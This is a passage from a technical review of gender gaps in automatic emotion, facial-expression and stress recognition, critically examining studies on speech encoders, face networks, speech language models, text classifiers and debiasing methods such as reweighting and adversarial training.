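A second version, which weighted the encoder's layers as the emotion classifier did, gave almost the same results. Across both versions, the correlations range from −0.58 to 0.56; 25 are positive and 23 are negative. Lin and colleagues concluded that little of the encoder's bias passes to the emotion classifier.

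The sign of the correlation depends on which recordings define "pleasant". For classifiers trained on MSP-Podcast, the correlation is 0.44 with the MESS clips and −0.43 with the BIIC-NNIME clips. The classifiers and their gaps are the same in both calculations, and only the association scores differ. This casts doubt on SpEAT as a measure of a stable property of an encoder.

#### Two explanations for the disagreement

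Lin and colleagues offer two reasons why their conclusion differs from that of Slaughter and colleagues. One is the amount of emotion data. Slaughter and colleagues trained on 1,800 clips, while every model in *Emo-bias* was trained on at least 4,000. A classifier with few examples may rely more on how the encoder already arranges the clips. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied the number of clips with everything else fixed. The correlations in the MESS row also do not shrink with more data, at 0.44 for MSP-Podcast and 0.31 for the much smaller CREMA-D.

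The other reason is that Slaughter and colleagues checked only whether the encoder and the classifier favoured the same group, while Lin and colleagues checked whether a stronger association went with a larger gap. These checks can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. If every encoder placed women closer to pleasant speech and every classifier favoured women on happiness by a similar amount, the directions would always agree but the correlation could be zero.

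Lin and colleagues' results show how much the first check depends on the corpus. WavLM has a d of 1.43. With WavLM as the encoder in all three cases, the valence gap was +10.7 points on BIIC-Podcast, +37.2 on BIIC-NNIME and −7.5 on MSP-IMPROV. In a test of direction, the two Mandarin corpora would count as evidence that the association carries through, and MSP-IMPROV would count as evidence against it.

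The valence gap is also an imprecise measure. If a classifier labels women "happy" more readily than men, the extra false positives can offset the extra correct detections and leave F1 almost unchanged. The gap in false positives for happiness would show this tendency more directly.

#### What 15 encoders can show

With 15 encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. Only four of the 48 correlations pass this threshold, and they are two near-duplicate pairs. Both versions for BIIC-NNIME are positive, and both for MSP-IMPROV are negative.

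The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 15 encoders would find a significant result only about three times in ten. A measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.24 to 0.71. Several of the encoders are also closely related, such as APC and VQ-APC, so they provide less information than 15 unrelated ones would.

A correlation across encoders also cannot detect an effect that all of them share. All 15 place women closer to pleasant speech, and the classifiers in *Emo-bias* recognized happiness better in women in five of the six corpora. The shared association could have contributed to that advantage without producing any correlation, but so could the larger share of happy clips among women.

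Research on text has also produced mixed results. Slaughter and colleagues cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who mostly found no correlation between bias in a model's representations and bias in later tasks, and Steed and colleagues (2022), who found a slight link in one of two tasks.

### Whether the corpus matters more than the encoder

The main argument that the corpus causes the gap is that different encoders trained on the same emotion data had much the same gap for any given emotion, while the same encoders had quite different gaps on BIIC-Podcast and MSP-Podcast.

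Lin and colleagues argue that the bias can come only from the training data or the encoder, because all their models use the same type of classifier. But the models were also tested on the same speakers, so the agreement among their results points to the corpus as a whole, including its speakers and labels, more than to the training clips in particular.

The filter-bank baseline is a better test of whether the pre-trained encoders cause the gap, because it has no pre-training. On BIIC-Podcast its valence gap was 36.0 points, against 27.5 for wav2vec 2.0, 14.5 for HuBERT and 10.7 for WavLM, so pre-training is not necessary for the gap on that corpus. On BIIC-NNIME, however, the baseline's gap was 5.4 points, against 37.2 for WavLM, so the encoders may contribute more there.

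In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues separated the two causes more cleanly by keeping the encoder frozen while they made the training clips more skewed. The encoder therefore cannot explain why the gap grew. It can explain only part of the gap that remained with balanced data.

One exception is the study by Wagner and colleagues, in which the direction of the valence gap on MSP-Podcast differed between the pre-trained transformers and CNN14, so the corpus alone did not determine it. CNN14 differed from the transformers in both architecture and pre-training, though, and its predictions were so poor that its gap may be weak evidence about the effect of either.

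All of this evidence concerns small classifiers or prediction layers on top of speech encoders. Pang and colleagues note that fairness studies have mostly used fixed encoders and have rarely tested speech language models, which may behave differently.

### ViT and CLIP on faces

The case for an architectural cause is stronger for faces, where Hosseini and colleagues found the most bias in ViT and CLIP and the least in ResNet and XceptionNet. All seven networks trained on the same merged photographs, but much else differed between them. The table shows the training settings and three of the four gender measures, on which lower scores mean smaller gaps.

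| Network | Uses attention | Training | Learning rate | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | Full, 30 epochs | 10⁻³ | 11.6 | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| XceptionNet | No | Full, 30 epochs | 10⁻³ | 12.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| MobileNet | No | Full, 30 epochs | 10⁻³ | 12.7 | 15.6 | 11.8 |
| ViT | Yes | Full, 30 epochs | 10⁻⁵ | 13.4 | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| CLIP | Yes | Fine-tuned, 5 epochs | 10⁻³ | 11.0 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
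| POSTER | Yes | Fine-tuned, 5 epochs | 10⁻⁵ | 10.6 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| CEPrompt | Yes | Fine-tuned, 5 epochs | 10⁻³ | 10.2 | 13.7 | 11.6 |

Of the four networks that use attention, ViT has the highest score on equalized odds and the other three have the lowest. If attention itself widened the gap, the four should score high as a group. They do so only on average recall gaps, and three of the four had the shorter training schedule.

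ViT was the most accurate of the three networks, followed by ResNet and then CLIP, so the comparison does not hold accuracy fixed. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that CLIP did badly because they tuned only the part that makes the final decision. CLIP's gap therefore reflects image features from its earlier training on pictures and text, while ViT's reflects 30 epochs of training on emotion labels. They also did not match the networks for size or pre-training.

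ViT and ResNet give the fairest comparison because both were trained in full for 30 epochs. ViT had the larger gap on every measure, but its learning rate was a hundred times smaller, and a more accurate network may also have learned more of the link between women and happy faces in the training labels. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to train networks of similar size from the same starting point and repeat each run several times. When Domnich and Anbarjafari ranked architectures in an earlier study, the order depended on whether the networks were trained on men or women.

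### Where encoders hold information about sex

An encoder can pass on a bias only if its output carries information about the speaker's sex. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the output of one layer. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) probed 11 speech encoders in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. At each encoder's best layer, the probe identified the speaker's sex in 98.8 to 99.4 percent of validation clips, and accuracy stayed high in every layer. Probes for emotion were most accurate in the middle layers, from the 7th to the 15th depending on the encoder, at 92 to 96 percent.

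The emotion figures are less impressive than they look because about 84 percent of the clips came from two corpora in which all speech is labelled "neutral". A probe that always guessed "neutral" would therefore be right about 84 percent of the time, and a probe could also do well by recognising which corpus a clip came from. Networks trained only to tell speakers apart reached 90 to 94 percent on emotion in the same test. The result for sex is more secure, and it means any layer that an emotion classifier reads will also reveal the speaker's sex.

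A probe shows that information is available, but not that the emotion classifier uses it. *EMO-Debias* provides indirect evidence that it does, using a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. If female and male clips of the same emotion had looked alike in the encoder's output, a skewed training set would have affected both sexes equally, but the gap grew with the skew. The classifier must have relied on features that differ by sex, though these could include differences in how women and men express an emotion as well as general differences between female and male voices.

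A direct test would be to erase the information about sex from the encoder and see whether the gap shrinks. The result would be hard to interpret, however. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, show that an encoder can hold the same information in several places at once. In BERT, a text model, they found a set of directions from which a classifier could predict a person's gender as accurately as from the full representation. After they removed those directions, a new classifier could still predict gender from what was left. An emotion classifier could also use the remaining information about sex, so an unchanged gap would not prove that sex was irrelevant.

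LEACE, a stronger erasure method, removed nearly all the gender information in BERT but left more of it in the speech encoder HuBERT when tested on new data. Naowarat and colleagues found no compact set of directions in HuBERT that held all the information about who was speaking and also worked for new speakers. A convincing erasure test would therefore need to show, on people who were not in the training data, that a new probe can no longer identify sex, that emotion is still readable, and that the gap has changed.

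#### Evidence from other speech tasks

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) tested each layer of seven self-supervised encoders and Whisper on two other tasks, transcribing speech and identifying the speaker. They trained a single linear layer on the output of each encoder layer, so most of any gap must come from the encoder. Gaps between groups of speakers appeared from the first layers. Fine-tuning the encoders for transcription made them more accurate but hardly changed the gaps, even with a method designed to reduce them.

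This supports the idea that pre-training can leave a model with a bias that fine-tuning doesn't easily remove, but sex was not the main problem. Transcription was worst for children and non-native speakers. The encoders did worse at identifying women in most layers, but the gender gap in transcription barely changed from layer to layer. It is unknown whether a gap in emotion recognition would be equally resistant to fine-tuning.

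*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how an encoder's structure could cause unequal results. Shamsaie and Modarressi generated 28,800 synthetic clips, one for each combination of 120 sentences, 24 voices varying in gender, age and accent, and ten speaking styles. In an encoder's representation, they found the eight directions that best separate the sentences and the eight that best separate the voices. They measured the overlap Λ between the two sets, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if identical.

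Suppose two groups of speakers have average vectors a distance δ apart, and a linear classifier reads only the sentence directions. The typical difference D between its outputs for the two groups, as a root mean square, then satisfies

D² = δ²Λ / 8.

With an overlap of 0.2, the output differs by about 0.16δ between groups that say the same things in the same styles. Λ had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured disparity across ten encoders. Much of this follows from the assumptions, because the formula makes D² proportional to Λ. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained an adapter, a small added network, to keep the directions apart. It cut Λ by 72 percent and roughly halved the gaps, which is close to the 47 percent reduction in D that the formula predicts.

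The formula and the correlation concern the overlap between voice and meaning, but the relevant overlap for emotion recognition is between voice and speaking style. Shamsaie and Modarressi define both overlaps in the same way, so a future study could test whether the overlap between voice and style predicts an emotion classifier's gender gap.

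## Gaps that depend on the signal: voice, face, words and stress detection

The gender gap can also differ for the same people depending on which signal a model uses. A video of an angry person contains a voice, a face and words, and any of these signals, or modalities, may make one sex's emotion easier to recognise. Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*, list "modality sensitivity" as a cause of gender bias, along with data imbalance and label skew, but do not define it. The first study they cite for it, by Hosseini and colleagues, used only photographs, so it could not compare modalities.

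A testable definition is that the gap changes in size or direction when the channel changes while the people and the labels stay the same. For two channels A and B, the change is

(women's score on A − men's score on A) − (women's score on B − men's score on B).

Suppose a voice model detects anger in 70 percent of women's angry clips and 60 percent of men's, while a face model detects it in 55 percent of women's and 65 percent of men's in the same videos. The gap, women's rate minus men's, is +10 points for the voice model and −10 for the face model, a difference of 20 points.

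Researchers comparing the gender gap in voice and face models have to score both against the same labels, because annotators may judge a clip differently when they only hear it than when they also see it. If the researchers used CREMA-D's separate voice and face labels, the gap could differ between the models because the labels differ.

Modality sensitivity is separate from the claim that men and women express emotion differently. If women showed happiness more clearly than men by the same amount in face and voice, both channels would favour women equally and modality sensitivity would be zero. The gaps can also differ between channels when men and women express emotion in the same way, for example if the face model was trained on skewed photographs and the voice model on balanced clips.

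### Pitch and facial expressiveness

Men generally have longer and heavier vocal folds than women, so their voices are lower. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) gives typical average pitches of 120 Hz for men and 220 Hz for women. In *Voice analytics in the wild*, a simple statistical model identified a speaker's sex from vocal features with 97 percent accuracy on recordings from the best device and 87 percent on smartphone recordings.

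Pitch varies with both gender and emotion. Suppose excitement raises everyone's pitch by a quarter, from 120 to 150 Hz for a typical man and from 220 to 275 Hz for a typical woman. A classifier that labels every clip above 180 Hz "excited" would always give the woman that label, even when she is calm, and never give it to the man. Its recall for excitement would be 100 percent for her and zero for him, although both raise their pitch by the same proportion.

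Comparing each clip with the speaker's usual pitch would remove this gap. It would not remove a gap that arose because men expressed excitement differently, raising their pitch by only a tenth. Studies that find a gap in a voice model rarely separate these two cases.

The evidence that women and men express emotion differently is more direct for faces. Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades (2023), in *Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, review studies in which women smiled more often and more broadly than men, raised their inner eyebrows more, and were less likely to display anger. In posed smiles, the upward movement was stronger in men and the sideways movement was stronger in women.

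If women smile more often than men, a collection of photographs will contain more happy women than happy men, which is label skew. A model may also recognise women's smiles more easily if they are broader, even when the dataset is balanced.

If human listeners show the same gap as a model, the gap is unlikely to come only from the model's design. In Lausen and Schacht's listening experiments, the speaker's sex affected how well people recognised emotions in invented words, negative nouns, ordinary and invented sentences, and sounds such as laughter. It made no significant difference for positive nouns, neutral nouns or neutral sentences. The effect also varied by emotion, so a speech model whose gap changes direction between emotions resembles human listeners in this respect.

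### Which parts of the face networks use

Manresa-Yee and colleagues also tested whether networks rely on different parts of women's and men's faces. They labelled AffectNet photographs by hand as female or male and drew 1,587 of each sex for each of six expressions. A face detector then discarded unusable images, leaving about 7,200 photographs of women and 6,500 of men. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network pre-trained on general images, on the photographs of women only, of men only and of both.

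To find the important regions, the researchers used LIME, a method that hides patches of a photograph, records how the network's output changes, and estimates how much each patch contributed to the answer. They kept the five most important patches in each photograph, warped every face to a standard outline so that the eyes and mouths lined up, and averaged the results into heatmaps.

Heatmaps of facial emotion recognition networks trained and tested on women differed from those of networks trained and tested on men. For happiness, both kinds of network relied on the lower face, but those trained on men also used the cheeks. For disgust, networks trained on women relied on the mouth and chin, while those trained on men relied on the area between the mouth and the eyes. The heatmaps for sadness, fear and anger differed less.

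These differences come mainly from the training photographs. When Manresa-Yee and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, the maps for female and male test faces usually paired up if the expression and training set were the same. So a network trained on men used much the same regions on women's faces as on men's. The maps show which regions a network relies on but not which features it responds to there, so two networks could both rely on the brow but respond to different things in it.

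The recall figures are more informative about the gap. The table gives them in percent, with women's first, and their averages match the published accuracies.

| Expression | Trained on both | Trained on men | Trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 82 / 76 | 80 / 76 | 70 / 40 |
| Surprise | 58 / 51 | 40 / 36 | 56 / 32 |
| Disgust | 57 / 51 | 45 / 46 | 53 / 47 |
| Fear | 37 / 36 | 48 / 46 | 41 / 40 |
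| Sadness | 48 / 53 | 41 / 42 | 43 / 44 |
| Anger | 47 / 49 | 25 / 41 | 48 / 54 |
| Average | 55 / 53 | 47 / 48 | 52 / 43 |

Recall was higher for women on happiness and for men on anger, whichever sex supplied the training photographs. For the networks trained on both sexes, the 95 percent interval around each gap is about ±3 to 4 points. Chance therefore probably does not explain the gaps on happiness, surprise and disgust, but it could explain the gap on anger, which is within that range.

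Each expression made up about a sixth of the test images, but networks trained on women labelled about 25 percent of men's faces "angry" and 8 percent "happy". Networks trained on men labelled about 22 percent of women's faces "happy" and 9 percent "angry". Uneven training labels cannot explain these errors, because the training sets contained similar numbers of each expression.

Manresa-Yee and colleagues suggest that women are generally more expressive, so a network trained on women's broad smiles would miss men's fainter ones. Face shape could produce the same pattern if a network trained only on women's faces classifies a typical man's brow as lowered. The annotation bias that Chen and Joo reported in AffectNet could also contribute.

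### Speech with and without a transcript

The MELD-ST benchmark comes closer to a direct test of modality sensitivity. Pang and colleagues gave five speech language models the same labelled recordings twice, once as audio alone and once with a correct transcript. The audio already contains the words, so the transcript mainly removes the need to recognise them.

The lines come from the sitcom *Friends*, in English and in matching Japanese and German versions. They use the seven emotion labels of the original MELD corpus. The test set has 3,000 lines, 1,527 from female speakers and 1,473 from male speakers. Pang and colleagues assigned each speaker's sex by hand from the video, the audio and the cast list, and left out lines with several speakers.

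The average gap combines recall, false positive rate, weighted F1 and accuracy. The first two columns of figures show the result for all three languages together, without and with the transcript. The last three show the change in the average gap in each language. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Weighted F1 | Average gap | Change, English | Change, Japanese | Change, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
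| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 44.8 → 50.0 | 5.55 → 3.30 | −3.1 | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 → 42.3 | 5.27 → 4.00 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 → 34.6 | 5.51 → 4.44 | +2.1 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 45.9 → 52.7 | 4.43 → 4.95 | −1.8 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Ultravox | 27.4 → 32.5 | 1.94 → 4.93 | +4.7 | +2.2 | +0.8 |

(The change for Kimi-Audio in English follows from its four separate gaps, because the published average does not match them.)

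Adding the transcript narrowed Voxtral's gender gap in all three languages and widened Ultravox's in all three. For Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-mini-audio, the effect varied by language. Overall, the gap narrowed in nine of the 15 combinations of model and language. Pang and colleagues conclude that adding text often improves recognition but does not reliably reduce the gender gap.

The average also combines measures that moved in different directions. With GPT-4o-mini-audio, the transcript reduced the recall gap from 9.6 to 8.1 points but increased the accuracy gap from 4.0 to 5.3, and the average rose slightly. The recall gap fell in every model except Ultravox.

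Pang and colleagues report only the size of each gap, not which sex scored higher. Voxtral's accuracy gap fell from 5.2 to 1.8 points, a change of 3.4 points if the same sex scored higher both times, or about 7 points if the lead switched.

#### Six leading characters

Three leading women and three leading men speak most of the lines in *Friends*, so a model that does badly on one of the men, such as Ross, will have a lower score for men. Pang and colleagues give the number of lines for each sex but not the number of speakers. The Japanese and German versions have different voices but the same characters and scenes.

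If accuracy varied between characters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the averages for three women and three men would vary by about ±16 points from one cast to another, even if the model were equally accurate for both sexes in general. None of the five models has a gap above 8 points in any language.

Chance also inflates the recall gaps. In MELD, nearly half of the lines are neutral, while fear and disgust each make up only 2 to 3 percent. With this mix, even if true recall were 50 percent for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average recall gap of about 5 points on all 3,000 lines and nearly 10 points in a single language. Many of the measured recall gaps are no larger than that.

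The change in the gender gap when a transcript is added to the audio is better evidence than any single gap, because both conditions use the same characters and lines. It shows that the signal can affect the gap for these models on this material. The benchmark cannot establish which sex does better with a transcript in general. The models are also small and weaker than current ones, so newer systems may respond differently to a transcript. Pang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2-Audio with a penalty on gender gaps, but that tests a remedy rather than the effect of adding a transcript.

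### Emotion in written posts

The evidence from text points more consistently in one direction. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* covers 1.7 million posts by about 147,000 users of TalkLife, a platform for sharing feelings. Users tag each post with a mood and state their own gender, so the labels come from the person who felt the emotion.

Before the analysis, the researchers registered two competing predictions. Errors might be higher for women, because women are often under-represented in training data, or higher for men, because women express emotions more openly and men report more difficulty describing their feelings.

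They tested dictionary methods, which look up the emotional tone of words, as well as trained classifiers and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They reduced every output to "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and measured two kinds of error:

- Valence error is the share of wrong answers when the classifier chooses between positive and negative, such as "positive" for a post tagged "sad".
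- Salience error is the share of "neutral" answers among the neutral and correct ones.

If a classifier labels a third of sad posts positive, a third neutral and a third negative, both errors are 50 percent, and it misclassifies two-thirds of the posts in total.

Valence errors were significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment, in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, and in 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag. They were never significantly higher for women. These counts exclude the language models, which were not in the registered plan, but all of those models also made more errors on men's posts.

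With so many posts, even small differences are significant, so the researchers also estimated the practical effect. If equal shares of two groups feel an emotion, and a classifier misses a share e of women's posts and e + Δ of men's, an all-female group will appear to express it more often by

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1.

If a classifier misses 40 percent of women's sad posts and 46 percent of men's, women will seem 11 percent sadder than men who are equally sad. This false difference exceeded 10 percent in 48 percent of the combinations of classifier and mood tag. It averaged 24 percent for "excited", 17 percent for "furious", 9 percent for "stressed" and 5 percent for "angry".

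In the same study's test on event descriptions, human readers also made more errors on men's writing than on women's. Annotators could pass such errors on to the classifiers through training labels. But the dictionary methods, which do not train on labelled posts, also made more errors on men, so training labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A mood tag also describes the author's mood, which the text may not be about. If men more often than women tag a post "happy" and then write about football, a classifier that judges the text correctly will still be marked wrong. The researchers did not separate this possibility from a difference in how clearly men and women write about feelings.

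These results alone do not show that the gender gap depends on the signal, because the posts and the speech corpora come from different people and have different labels. They do suggest that, on MELD-ST, using a transcript should shift the gap in women's favour if men's words are harder to classify than women's. Testing this would require signed gaps, which show which gender is classified more accurately.

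### Stress classifiers

Few studies of stress classifiers report results for women and men separately. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025) notes that research on bias in affective computing has focused on facial expressions and depression. Shelke and colleagues call gender fairness "largely underexplored" in stress detection. Two common test sets are SUSAS, which contains speech under simulated and actual stress, and Ulm-TSST, a German corpus of people giving a stressful talk. Most work on them pools women and men.

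#### Voice and face together

Shelke and colleagues measured gender gaps in stress detection on three sets of videos, SAVSD, AVD and StressID, in which people gave a short speech under pressure. They recorded SAVSD with a cheap smartphone. The stress labels for SAVSD and AVD come from questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards, and those for StressID combine self-reports with body signals. Two programs measured the face and the voice in every second of video, and a recurrent network combined the measurements to predict whether the person was stressed.

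The main comparison method, MAML, trains a network so that it can adapt to a new task from a few examples, here one, three or five per class. It does nothing to reduce bias. The table gives the absolute gap in recall for stressed people, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Women, of whom stressed | Men, of whom stressed | Accuracy | Recall gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
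| SAVSD | 34, 21 | 94, 45 | 54–55% | 13–20 points | 19 points |
| StressID | 13, 9 | 40, 28 | 66% | 16–20 points | 26 points |
| AVD | 35, 20 | 66, 35 | 60% | 18–24 points | 21 points |

The last column is an estimate. The published figures are consistent with test sets of only 6 stressed women and 14 stressed men for SAVSD, 3 and 8 for StressID, and 5 and 10 for AVD. With samples this small, a classifier with a true recall of 60 percent for both sexes would show average gaps of about 19, 26 and 21 points by chance alone. The measured gaps are about that size or smaller.

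MAML's accuracy was also low, at 66 percent. About 70 percent of the participants in StressID count as stressed, so a program that always answered "stressed" would have been slightly more accurate. Shelke and colleagues report that their own method, which adds a fairness penalty, has a smaller recall gap in most settings, but the same small test sets make that comparison less reliable.

The paper reports absolute gaps, so the results do not show whether the classifiers missed more stressed women or more stressed men. The experiment also fused voice and face into one input, so it cannot test modality sensitivity, which the paper names as a cause.

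#### Body, face and voice compared

Chaptoukaev, Strizhkova and colleagues (2023) compared stress detection from different signals in *StressID*. They recorded 47 men and 18 women during 11 tasks, such as counting backwards by sevens, describing their own strengths and weaknesses, and watching a relaxing video. Sensors measured heart activity, skin conductance and breathing, and a camera recorded face and voice. After each task, participants rated their stress from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more counted as stressed.

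To study the effect of having fewer women than men, they repeated their tests on all 18 women and 18 randomly chosen men, and averaged the results over five random selections of men. The table compares F1 on this balanced subset with F1 on all participants, for the tasks that had all three kinds of recording.

| Channel | All participants | Equal numbers of women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Body signals | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
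| Face | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Voice | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.07 |
| All three | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |

Chaptoukaev and colleagues suggest that the balanced data helped because a model trained mostly on men may do badly on women. However, the increases are smaller than the variation between runs. Each score also covers women and men together, so an increase could come from better results for either group or both, and the figures do not show whether any channel has a gender gap.

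Researchers could repeat the experiment with a separate score for each sex, since the same people supplied all three signals and their own ratings serve as labels throughout. With 18 women, the result would still be imprecise. In the main tests, Chaptoukaev and colleagues also split the data by task instead of by person, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data.

#### Body signals and voice alone

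Pfeifer, Vhaduri and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling*, built decision trees to predict stress and fatigue in 69 college students, about 63 percent men. Adjusting the decision thresholds cut the demographic parity gap by 88 percent and the equalized odds gap by 54 percent over 30 runs. The original models must have had gaps, but we can't tell from these percentages how large the gaps were or which sex they favoured.

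Hemakom, Atiwiwat and Israsena (2023), in *ECG and EEG based detection and multilevel classification of stress*, built models from heart and brain signals for a mixed group and for each sex separately. They reasoned that women's responses to stress may change over the menstrual cycle, so a model that ignores sex could lose accuracy.

*A Cross Gender and Cross Lingual Study on Acoustic Features* (Zuo and Fung, 2011) found that voice stress classifiers transferred poorly between the sexes. Accuracy averaged 84 percent when the training and test speakers had the same sex and language. It fell by an average of 27 percent across three languages when the classifier was trained on one sex and tested on the other. Shelke and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a gender gap, but a loss of accuracy on the other sex doesn't show that a classifier is less accurate for women or for men. A classifier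 could lose 27 percent in both directions and still be equally accurate for women and men when trained on both.

The drop could come from the ordinary pitch difference between women's and men's voices, or from stress changing their voices differently. *Voice as objective biomarker of stress* cites evidence that women report more vocal symptoms than men. In *Measuring Stress in Health Professionals Over the Phone Using Automatic Speech Analysis*, researchers selected the features that best tracked stress separately for each sex. For both, these were mainly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the sound's spectrum. The sample was too small to train a classifier, and even when stress affects the same feature in two voices, it can change that feature by different amounts or in opposite directions.

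Studies of voice-based Parkinson's detection also disagree about whether results are better for men or women. Akhaddar and colleagues list two studies with better results for men and three with better results for women, and their own models did better on women in the larger datasets.

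## What happens to the gap when a suspected cause is corrected

Debiasing means changing the data, the training objective or the model to shrink a gap between groups. It can also test a suspected cause of the gap, but only if the method corrects that cause and changes nothing else. For example, if researchers correct only label skew and the gap shrinks, label skew contributed to it.

Some methods shrink a gap whatever its cause. For example, Pfeifer and colleagues adjusted the decision thresholds of their stress models. A new threshold can compensate for skewed labels, a weak signal or a poor encoder, so a smaller gap afterwards doesn't show what caused it.

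A gap can also shrink because the better-served sex loses accuracy. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) includes a test of sub-sampling, which means training on a smaller, balanced selection of the data. Sub-sampling lowered one voice-based depression detector's F1 from 64.4 to 59.7 for women and raised it from 58.2 to 58.9 for men, so the gap fell from 6.2 points to 0.8.

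### How the main corrections work

*EMO-Debias* shows how the methods differ on a skewed version of CREMA-D. At a ratio of 1:20, the first training split has 240 angry clips of men and 12 of women, but 2 sad clips of men and 58 of women.

**Reweighting** keeps every clip and makes the scarce ones count for more. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, multiply the training penalty for a clip by

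n(e) / n(e, s),

where n(e) is the number of clips with emotion e and n(e, s) is the number of those that come from sex s. An angry woman's clip gets a weight of 252/12 = 21 and an angry man's 252/240 = 1.05. Women and men then have equal total weight within anger, so a classifier no longer gains by treating a male voice as evidence of anger.

Downsampling discards clips until both sexes have the same number for each emotion. In this split, it would keep 12 angry clips and 2 sad clips of each sex, and 166 of the 1,776 clips overall.

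**Worst-group training** computes the average penalty separately for women and men, and at each step reduces only the larger one. A variant first adds λ/√n to each sex's average penalty, where n is the number of clips from that sex and λ is a constant. The smaller group gets the larger addition because a network can memorise a small group's clips and still do badly on new people from that group. With λ = 4, the variant adds 0.21 for women and 0.11 for men in this split.

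Worst-group training does not directly address label skew. A classifier that labels men's ambiguous expressions as angry and women's as sad may make as many errors on men as on women, leaving no worse-off group for the training to focus on.

**Adversarial training**, introduced earlier, adds a second network, the adversary, that predicts the speaker's sex. The emotion model trains to minimise

(emotion error) − λ × (adversary's error),

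so it benefits when the adversary fails. This tests whether the gap depends on the model's access to the speaker's sex. The clips and labels stay as they were.

### The first attempt in speech

Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019) made the first attempt to reduce a gender gap in this field, in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*. They trained a convolutional network on an early release of MSP-Podcast to predict arousal and tried two methods of reducing the gap, one of them adversarial. Women supplied 18 percent of the training clips and 67 percent of the test clips.

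The first method used an adversary trained to predict sex from the model's predicted arousal and the true label, given as "low" or "high". Because the adversary already had the true label, the predicted arousal was useful only if it carried further information about sex. Removing that information moves the model towards equalized odds. The second method had no adversary and added the recall gaps between the sexes for low and high arousal to the training penalty.

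| Method | CCC | CCC gap | Recall gap, low plus high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| Adversarial | 0.518 | +0.072 | +0.038 |
| Recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |

Adversarial training reversed the gap, but the model lost almost a quarter of its overall CCC, and its validation scores varied widely when only the random starting point changed. The recall penalty removed about a quarter of the CCC gap with little loss in performance. Its recall figure may overstate the improvement, because Gorrostieta and colleagues add the signed gaps for low and high arousal, so gaps in opposite directions cancel.

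Gorrostieta and colleagues suspected two causes, a shortage of women in the training data and hand-designed sound features that suit low-pitched voices better. Neither method changed the number of women or the features, so the experiment tested neither cause. Wagner and colleagues later used transformers that learn their own features, and found only a slight disadvantage for women on arousal in MSP-Podcast. The large gap found in 2019 therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of the corpus.

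### Thirteen methods on skewed speech data

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues compared 13 debiasing methods, eight of which need gender labels during training. They used the 1:20 training sets and did not change the test sets. The table gives results for the WavLM encoder. The last two methods in the table use no gender labels.

| Method | Macro-F1, MSP-Podcast | Recall gap | Parity gap | Macro-F1, CREMA-D | Recall gap | Parity gap |
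|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Worst-group training | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Worst-group, adjusted for size | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on recall and false-positive gaps | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
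| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Low-variance regularisation | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Learning from failure | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Reweighting cut the recall gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.19 to 0.08, the same gap as in models trained on a 1:1 ratio. It removed the part of the gap caused by the skew in the training data, but not the rest.

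Reweighting lowered macro-F1 on MSP-Podcast from 0.43 to 0.37, a loss of one-seventh, although Lin and colleagues describe it as "comparable to that of the baseline". With the XLS-R encoder, it fell from 0.41 to 0.36. The loss was 0.01 or less only on CREMA-D.

#### The adversarial result

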